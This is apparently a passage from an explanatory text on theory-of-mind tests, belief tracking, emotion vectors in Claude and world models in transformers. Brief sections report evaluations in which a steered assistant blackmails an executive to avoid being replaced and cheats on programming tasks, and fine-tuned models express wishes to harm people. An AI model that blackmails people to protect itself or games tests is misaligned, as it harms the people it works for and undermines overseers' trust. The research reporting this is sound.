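If the question is new, these shortcuts fail and the model has to work out an answer. That requires knowing physics, but not necessarily modeling the professor's mind. When the professor is right, a model that reasons about the facts will make the same prediction as one that reasons about the professor's beliefs.

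The difference shows when the professor's beliefs depart from the facts, or from what most physicists think. The professor might misunderstand the question, or might reject dark matter and believe that the law of gravity needs changing. If they stated that belief earlier in the interview, a good predictor should expect an answer based on it. But a model could predict this just from having learned that critics of dark matter tend to mention changing the law of gravity. It would have to reason from the professor's own beliefs only if nobody with those beliefs had answered the question before.

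A test of whether a model represents beliefs therefore needs a person with a false belief, in a situation the model can't have memorised. Psychologists developed this kind of test for children in the 1980s.

### Sam and the bag of popcorn

In one version of the false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While Sally is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child taking the test then has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally believes the marble is still there. A child who can only think about where the marble really is will say the box.

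The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions of such tests, and in early 2023 he reported that the best of them performed at the level of nine-year-old children. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, assigned a probability of 99 per cent to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When Sam then opened the bag and looked inside, the model predicted "popcorn".

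*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, with altered versions of the bag story and of one in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. The changes were small, but they meant that the character should no longer have a false belief. The model kept giving the answer that had been right for the original story.

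| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
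| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

The failures depended on small details. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer about what Sam believes, but it correctly continued "She loves eating" with "popcorn". Ullman originally reported that it got this wrong too, but an extra space in his prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

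Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly and then fails at 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply. But a model can also answer wrongly for reasons other than a failure to reason about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories step by step. Their results suggest that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is inside. That missing inference can't explain the mistake about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

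Ullman suggests the model made that mistake because it had read many stories like the Sally and Anne test and learned that people in them look in the wrong place. A calculation shows why training might not correct this. Suppose 95 per cent of the stories with a misleading label describe someone who believes it. A model that always gives the false belief a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20 at that word. Checking whether the bag is transparent could reduce the loss by at most that much, and only on a rare kind of story. If half the stories had a detail like the transparent bag, a model that ignored it would have an average loss of 0.69.

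GPT-3.5's answer may have been a good prediction of what the typical author of such a story would write, even if it was wrong about Sam. People who describe a bag with the wrong label are usually setting up a false belief.

Later models did better on the standard tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kosinski in which a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), the most advanced models now match people on many tests of this kind, but small changes to the format can still make them fail. Even when a model correctly states what someone believes, it doesn't always act accordingly.

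### False beliefs in 41 open models

Most of these results come from commercial assistants, so they can't show what pretraining contributed. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models from five families, including many base models. In their stories, one character puts an object in one place and another character moves it. The key difference between versions is whether the first character is there to see the move. Each story mentions both places exactly twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so a model can't get the answer from how often or in what order the places are mentioned.

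The stories end with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log p(original place) − log p(new place)

A positive value means the model favours the original place, which is right only if John didn't see the move. A model that always favours the same place therefore gets half the stories right.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, and always in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4 per cent. The best models reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people who read the same stories. A base version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters was among the best, so pretraining alone can teach a model to take some account of what a character knows. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.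 The amount of training text and instruction tuning made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for size.

Trott and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities could explain people's answers. No model's probabilities explained them fully, because whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers beyond what the models predicted. People may be using something these models haven't learned from text, though larger models might still learn it.

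A second effect seems easier to learn from text. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place, as if the character had a false belief, after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was well within the range of the models' effects. One explanation is that writers tend to choose "thinks" when someone is mistaken, and say "knows" or describe the situation when they are not. Suppose writers use "thinks" for 60 per cent of mistaken characters and 20 per cent of those who are right, and both kinds are equally common. The writer's choice of "thinks" would then raise the probability that John is mistaken from 0.50 to 0.75, without any information about what John saw.

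### How a model looks up what a character knows

Accuracy on these stories doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, who fitted linear probes to the activations of two models with about seven billion parameters. The probes could decode what the main character believed separately from what was true. Steering along these representations also changed the models' test performance.

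In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out the steps in more detail, mainly in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer, and then Carla might fill a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know.

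While reading the story, the model seems to mark each person, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the markers for Carla and the cup alongside the drink's own marker. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find the marker for the second drink. In later layers, it uses that marker to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two steps a lookback.

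If the model uses order markers, copying activations from one story into another should sometimes produce an answer that is wrong for both. The researchers tested this with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Both stories end with the same question about Carla's cup, so the correct answers are "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". At that stage, the activations from the tea story carried only "the first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story was beer.

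The model could use the steps described so far to answer a simple question about what Carla had put in the cup. Beliefs become relevant when the story says who could see what. If Bob watched Carla, he should know that her cup holds coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another marker at the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions". At later tokens, the model uses this marker to look back at that sentence and bring in information about what Carla did. When the researchers copied the activations at this sentence from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't, the model answered as if Bob knew. This worked up to layer 23. In the next few layers, it worked only if they also copied the activations at the question, as one would expect if the model has to match markers in both places.

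Storing the markers may be a case of pre-caching, since they are useful mainly for later tokens. But Prakash and colleagues did not trace the training signal, and all three of their models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how much of the mechanism comes from pretraining.

The stories were also easier than a normal false-belief test. They stated who could see whom, and each person handled a different container, so someone who missed an event was ignorant of it rather than mistaken. The researchers studied only 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly, so their results explain how the model succeeds but not why models fail when someone makes the bag transparent. They also found signs of the same mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) makes the related proposal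 that a model separates belief from reality by how it routes information, not by keeping each in its own place.

### The character's belief and the author's

A model could track what characters believe without inferring anything about the author. Bob and Carla's beliefs follow from events in the story, much as the position on an Othello board follows from the moves. The author is outside the story, so to infer what the author believes, a model has to work out why someone would write these words and not others.

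The narrator's beliefs and the author's can differ in a single sentence. When the narrator of a detective novel writes that the butler seemed nervous, the narrator may suspect the butler, while the author knows he is innocent and wants the reader to suspect him too. A model that tracked only the narrator's beliefs would predict that the butler is guilty, but one that had learned how crime writers mislead readers would not, even if it could not explain what the narrator believes.

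The false-belief experiments concern characters, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about whether a model infers authors' beliefs. The encyclopedia and the reviews do test inferences about authors, but only simple ones, about which statements an author accepts and whether a customer is pleased. Testing more than this in ordinary text is difficult because few authors, apart from customers who leave a rating with their review, leave a separate record of what they believed at the time.

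## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Few authors record what they felt while writing, but researchers can instead ask a model to write stories about people in a chosen emotional state. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used such stories to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, represents emotions and whether these representations affect its behavior.

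The team expected such representations to form during pretraining. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. A model therefore predicts human writing better if it links situations to the emotions they cause, and emotions to what people do next. The sentiment neuron of 2017 was an early example, though it covered only a scale from negative to positive.

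Suppose that 100 situations make people angry, such as a wrong bill or a cancelled flight, and that anger shows in 100 ways, such as short sentences or a demand to see the manager. A model that linked each situation directly to each behaviour would have to learn 10,000 links. Learning which situations cause anger and how angry people write would take only 200, and would also help with a cause of anger that the model had never seen.

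The experiments test whether the model represents emotions and whether those representations affect its behaviour. The first could be true without the second, and both could be true without the model feeling anything. The experiments can't test for feeling, and Anthropic makes no claim about it. The training task doesn't show whether a model feels anything either, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns.

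### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". Claude wrote short stories in which a character experiences each emotion, without using the word for it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes the design as 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. Because every emotion had the same topics, the vector for "afraid" could not simply represent hospitals or dark streets.

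The researchers then ran the stories through Claude and recorded its activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged these from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

vₑ = h̄ₑ − (1/171) Σₖ h̄ₖ

where h̄ₑ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and the sum runs over all 171 emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. To remove other influences, the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the directions that accounted for half of the variation among these, and deleted those directions from every emotion vector.

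The overlap between an emotion's vector and the model's activations on a new text measures how strongly that vector is active. Similar emotions had similar vectors. The 171 vectors differed most along a direction that separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, a scale psychologists call valence. This direction accounted for about 27 per cent of their variation. For 45 of the words, it had a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be perfect agreement) with ratings people gave in a 1977 study. The second direction corresponded roughly to arousal, which separates excitement from calm, with a correlation of 0.66.

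A model could get some of this structure from individual words. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 2, the correlation for valence was already 0.48 in the token embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to each token before processing the context. The correlation for arousal depended much more on later processing, rising from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network.

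Anthropic also ran the vectors over a large collection of unrelated documents, and each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In Gemma, Hollowell found that the passages usually fitted the emotion but the single most active token often didn't. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so the emotion vectors carry some information. But they are more useful for finding emotional passages than for identifying the words responsible.

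### A dangerous dose of painkillers

A better test used prompts with little emotional wording. A user told Claude that they had taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. Only the dose varied between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

A detector for emotional words would have given the same reading every time. To respond to the number, the model has to use what it knows about the drug. Using that knowledge also helps it predict the text, since a reply to someone who has taken an overdose begins differently from a reply to someone who has taken a normal dose.

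But a vector for danger would behave the same way as a vector for fear. Peiris (2026) generalizes this objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. People describe situations in emotional language, so a method that looks for directions associated with emotional stories will also pick up representations of the situations. Steering can't easily distinguish the two, because steering towards "afraid" may also push the model towards representing danger.

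The objection matters a great deal for monitoring a model's emotions, but less for what prediction teaches. The prompt never states that the user is in danger, so whether the model infers danger, fear or both, it is inferring something the text doesn't say.

### Effects on what Claude prefers and does

To test whether the vectors influence Claude's choices, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". Claude chose between pairs of them. It tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated vectors for positive emotions.

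This correlation could arise even if the vectors did not influence Claude's preferences. Claude might reject fraud because of its post-training and also happen to associate fraud with unpleasant emotions. The researchers therefore steered the model with an emotion vector while it read one of the options. This changed how much Claude preferred that option, with positive emotions increasing the preference. Steering also affected misconduct in tests. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026), strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22 to 72 per cent, while steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

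These results are good evidence that the vectors can influence Claude, but not of how much a model normally relies on such information. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied this reliance in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, in the workshop paper *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They derived directions for eight emotions from labelled texts. A probe that used only these eight directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89 per cent accuracy in the smaller model and 91 per cent in the larger.

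Khan and colleagues then removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models themselves classify tweets. As a control, they removed random directions, changing the activations by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points more than the control in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was below 0.7 points in both models and was not statistically significant. The emotional information was easy to read from the activations, but these models' answers depended on it only slightly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could well differ.

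### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly "local", meaning they represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is writing or about to write, rather than continuously tracking the emotions of Claude's character. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, the vectors represent the child's emotions during the story and may return to representing those of Claude's character afterwards.

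In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was active while Claude read emails in which an executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. It became active again when Claude, playing an email assistant that was about to be replaced, considered what to do. It represented the executive's desperation first and then that of Claude's character. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary from a Stanford neuroscience lab, adds that the model represented the emotions of different characters in a text separately.

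One would expect this from training on prediction. In a dialogue between an angry customer and a patient shop assistant, the customer's anger most affects the next word while the customer is speaking, and the assistant's patience most affects it during the reply. The model doesn't need to keep the customer's anger active in the meantime, because it can look it up again when the customer next speaks, much as Llama 3 looked up what Bob knew.

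### Repeating the study on open models

Several outside researchers have applied the method to models with public parameters. Hollowell, at the University of North Carolina, followed the original procedure most closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 205,200 stories from the same instructions, and Hollowell ran them through the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Hollowell is the sole author of the preprint and checked a sample of 300 stories alone. The data and code are public, and a separate session of Claude Opus 4.8 found no errors when it recalculated the main results from the released files.

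van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a workshop paper from ETH Zurich, used two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had only nine stories per emotion, but they compared stories written by each of the two models. *Gemotions*, a project that its author published on the website Hugging Face without peer review, used a compressed version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

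| Study | Model | Correlation with human ratings of valence | Correlation with human ratings of arousal | Tested steering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 | No |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 | No |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 | No |
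| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | not reported | not reported | Yes |

The figures for the two smaller models come from whichever layer gave the highest correlation, whereas Hollowell chose the layer in advance. Even so, valence appears clearly in every model. *Gemotions* does not report a correlation with human ratings, but its main direction also runs from words like "terrified" to words like "cheerful". *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method and found a similar organisation by valence and arousal.

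Arousal is less reliable. In both of the smaller models, its correlation stayed at or below 0.21 when Apertus wrote the stories but exceeded 0.40 when Gemma wrote them. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite a correlation almost identical to Claude's, because the result depended on using all 171 emotions. With random sets of 27, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In *Gemotions*, the second direction separated spiteful emotions from peaceful ones and did not match arousal well.

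Other researchers have found much weaker evidence for the vectors' effects on behaviour than for the way they are arranged. *Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86 per cent of trials without steering, 89 per cent with "desperate" added, 91 per cent with "calm" subtracted and 82 per cent with "calm" added. These differences of three to five points from the unsteered rate go in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce them in samples of this size.

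### What the model inherits from pretraining

Anthropic concludes that the emotion vectors come from pretraining and that post-training changes how they activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the vectors for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and those for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

Part of the evidence comes from comparing Claude with its base model. Hollowell writes that the researchers took the emotion vectors from the finished model and measured their activity in both versions. The two versions' patterns had a correlation of 0.83 in neutral scenarios and 0.67 in challenging ones. The changes from post-training were consistent across scenarios, with a correlation of 0.90. The researchers also changed the base model's preferences by steering it with emotion vectors, a result described in an appendix.

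The comparison assumes that a given vector represents the same emotion in both models, but the researchers did not measure whether post-training had rotated it. Hollowell extracted the vectors directly from a base version of Gemma, which shows that pretraining alone can produce this arrangement. But Gemma is a different model, so this can't show how much Claude's vectors changed. Extracting vectors from the base and finished versions of one model would be a cleaner test. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) made a related comparison and found that emotion probes worked equally well on base models and their instruction-tuned versions, although post-training had rearranged the representations.

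In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested inheritance more directly, for character traits instead of emotions. They prompted saved checkpoints of OLMo-3, a base model with seven billion parameters, to continue texts about a character called Alex. The prompt described Alex as having either a certain trait, such as being evil, or its opposite. For each checkpoint, they subtracted the average activations for one kind of text from those for the other to get a vector for the trait.

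The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Vectors extracted during pretraining could still steer the finished assistant after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to their final versions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so later training refined them considerably. Traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

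What a model inherits from pretraining may come partly from earlier AI assistants, because recent training text includes their replies as well as human writing. A base model can learn from those replies how assistants express emotions. None of these studies separates the influence of the replies from that of novels, letters and forum posts.

### One assistant from many characters

Claude's users always seem to talk to the same character, even though a base model has to predict every kind of writer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation that draws on earlier work, including Andreas's account of how models infer authors' beliefs and intentions. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, figures in novels and robots in science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one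 of them, the Assistant.

The selection can begin without further training. If a developer gives a base model a document formatted as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. Post-training makes some of these replies more likely than others. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is also evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

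Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the Assistant being careful and 0.05 to it being malicious. Suppose also that a careful programmer writes insecure code without being asked 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so half the time. If a training example shows the Assistant writing insecure code unasked, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is malicious from 0.05 to 0.72. But if the user asked for insecure code, and both kinds of programmer would comply equally often, the probability stays at 0.05. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar effect.

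In experiments, models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space that tracks how closely a model keeps to its role as an assistant. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

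The persona selection model would explain why assistants express emotions that their developers probably didn't want. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did. If a language model predicts what a human-like character would do in the Assistant's position, it can reuse what it learned about frightened and frustrated people. This would also explain why the concept "desperate" applies both to an executive in an email and to Claude's own role.

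But the Assistant may not correspond to any single character in the training text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers, whose values it may also take on. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on stories about human characters, the Assistant adopted some of their traits, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant was like. These traits included arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Such quirks are unlikely to belong to a coherent character from pretraining, so the result fits less well with the idea that post-training selects one. They suggest that the model uses overlapping representations for the Assistant and for people in stories.

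Marks and colleagues also warn that their evidence may be biased. If representations inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, researchers will mostly find the inherited ones. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the post, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals that don't belong to any character. It adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make future models less like characters.

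### Two functions of emotion

Anthropic says that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of people feeling emotions and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The psychologists Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford dispute the term. They argue that emotions have two core functions and that the evidence for each in Claude is incomplete. Their objection is not that Claude lacks a body or conscious feelings.

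One function is to interpret situations. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on whether they see it as threatening, controllable or relevant to what they want. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something similar when it evaluates the emotional significance of a conversation. But they think a single consistent vector for each emotion is a poor match for human emotion. An analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found that no emotion had a consistent pattern of activity in particular brain regions. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that the vectors are probably representations of what emotion words mean, not emotional states.

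Some of this consistency comes from the method. Averaging over 1,200 stories about fear produces one vector for fear, however much the activations vary from story to story. Finding that vector therefore doesn't show that Claude represents every case of fear in the same way, or rule out the variability that Goldenberg and Gross are looking for.

The other function is to reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and affects what people remember, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross say that nothing comparable happens in Claude, because the model processes every token with the same fixed sequence of steps. In their view, an emotion vector changes the output the same way any other information in the context does.

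Goldenberg and Gross are right that a transformer can't speed up its computation for a single token. But it can change what it attends to, since attention depends on the activations, and it can vary how much reasoning it writes before it acts. Steering Claude with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more on programming tasks, in some cases without any emotional language in its reasoning, so the vector affects more than tone. This doesn't show a lasting change across several kinds of processing, however, which is the evidence of emotion Goldenberg and Gross would accept. Researchers could look for such a change by steering a model briefly, then measuring how its attention and the length of its reasoning change over the rest of the task.

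The neuroscientist Nicole Rust is more sympathetic to the functional definition in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. She compares the word "emotion" with "memory", which people use for laptops without suggesting that a laptop experiences remembering. As an example of a useful emotion, she describes a task in which Claude had used up much of its computing budget. The "desperate" vector became active, and Claude wrote that it needed to be efficient. Rust takes this to mean that the vector guided Claude's behaviour, but in this case the researchers only observed the two together. The low remaining budget might by itself have led Claude to try to be efficient.

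## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Nobody has a formula for fear or desperation, so it is hard to say exactly what a model that understood them would contain. For planetary orbits, physics supplies the answer. Johannes Kepler discovered in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with the law of gravity:

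F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law also explains tides and falling objects, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the law of gravity that Newton used to explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

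The model predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeats the planet's last position. Its error a hundred steps ahead was still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

### From positions to forces

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. A model that predicted orbits by working out forces should need few examples to learn this. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points on orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

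In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the predictions. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was close to Newton's law. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they replaced the transformer with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

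Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, each sample was 1,000 random points from the same test data, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions. That model may have learned one complicated function that no short formula describes, in which case the search would return whatever formula happened to fit each sample.

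Learning the planets' masses would also have done little to improve the model's predictions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the planet's path barely depends on that mass. A planet with a thousandth of the sun's mass has a year only 0.05 per cent shorter than that of a very light planet at the same average distance. The simulated planets were no heavier than this, so their masses hardly affected the training loss.

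Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing the force at two points in each test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses visibly affect the motion. The formula they recovered, m₁/eʳ, at least has the force falling with distance, but it is still not Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a model uses the true state when it learns something new. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to guess about the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. Their inductive bias probe measures this in four steps:

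1. The researchers choose the states that the model should have learned, such as the possible boards in Othello.
2. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of sequences with the labels of the states they lead to.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with 100 datasets, each with new random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

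A model that has learned the states should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state. It should also be able to give different labels to sequences that lead to different states. The two scores are

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

where R stands for respecting state, D for distinguishing state, and IB for inductive bias.

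Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a track with two positions, and each move is left, right or stay. Sequence A is "right, left" and sequence B is "stay, stay", so both end at position 1. Sequence C is "right, stay", which ends at position 2. The labels are random, so the two positions have the same label in half of the datasets.

| How the model chooses labels | A and B agree | A or B agrees with C | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
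|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| By the last move | 50% | 75% | 0 | 0.5 |
| One label for everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns show the scores rescaled, as in Vafa and colleagues' work, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Only the model that relies on position scores well on both. The model that relies on the last move treats B and C alike because both end with "stay", even though they lead to different positions.

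A solar system's state is a set of continuous quantities, so for orbits the researchers replaced the labels with random linear functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They then checked whether the model made similar predictions for similar states. Often it didn't, and it also often made similar predictions for very different states.

### Grouping positions by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to longer versions of the track and to Othello. They tested five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

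| Task and network | Top prediction legal | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track with five positions, LSTM | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Track with five positions, transformer | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, transformer without pretraining | not applicable | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The scores were high for tracks with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, the pretrained transformer did no better on the probe than one that started from random parameters.

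The models seemed to group states by which tokens could legally come next. On the five-position track, the three middle positions all allow the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.71 for pairs with different ones. For Othello, the figures were 0.46 and 0.63. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

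But the same paper has evidence that pretraining taught the Othello transformer a lot about the board. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, the pretrained model was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the model without pretraining. The pretrained model also did better on two other questions about the balance of discs.

The difference may arise partly because the probe gives unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. A model that tends to give similar boards similar labels will get a low D-IB, even though this is sensible for most real questions about a board.

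### A map behind the wrong turns

A 2026 study of another model suggests that grouping states by legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed world model. In 2024, Vafa and others had trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best model made legal turns 99 per cent of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was full of impossible streets. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

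Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside this model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least nine times out of ten. They also edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection near its destination. For 94 per cent of intersections, the model's next turn was then correct for the new location in more than half of the tests.

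Most of the illegal turns came from errors in the model's representation of the taxi's location. The model stores thousands of intersections in a limited number of dimensions, so their representations overlap. On unusually long routes, the signal for the true location weakens, and the signal for a wrong location can become stronger than it. Strengthening the signal for the true location raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

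Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so confusing them often does no harm. The model therefore groups states by legal moves while still distinguishing almost every state. It would take a similar analysis to establish whether the same is true of the networks that Vafa and colleagues tested on the track and on orbits.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the orbit model did learn about forces and that fine-tuning destroyed this knowledge. They repeated the experiment but left the pretrained model unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated with the true forces at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the model's own predictions correlated with them at only 0.05.

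Internò and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. The fine-tuning data may explain this loss, since every star in it had the same mass, while star masses varied in the pretraining data. The loss is a good reason not to treat a failure after fine-tuning as proof that a model never had the information.

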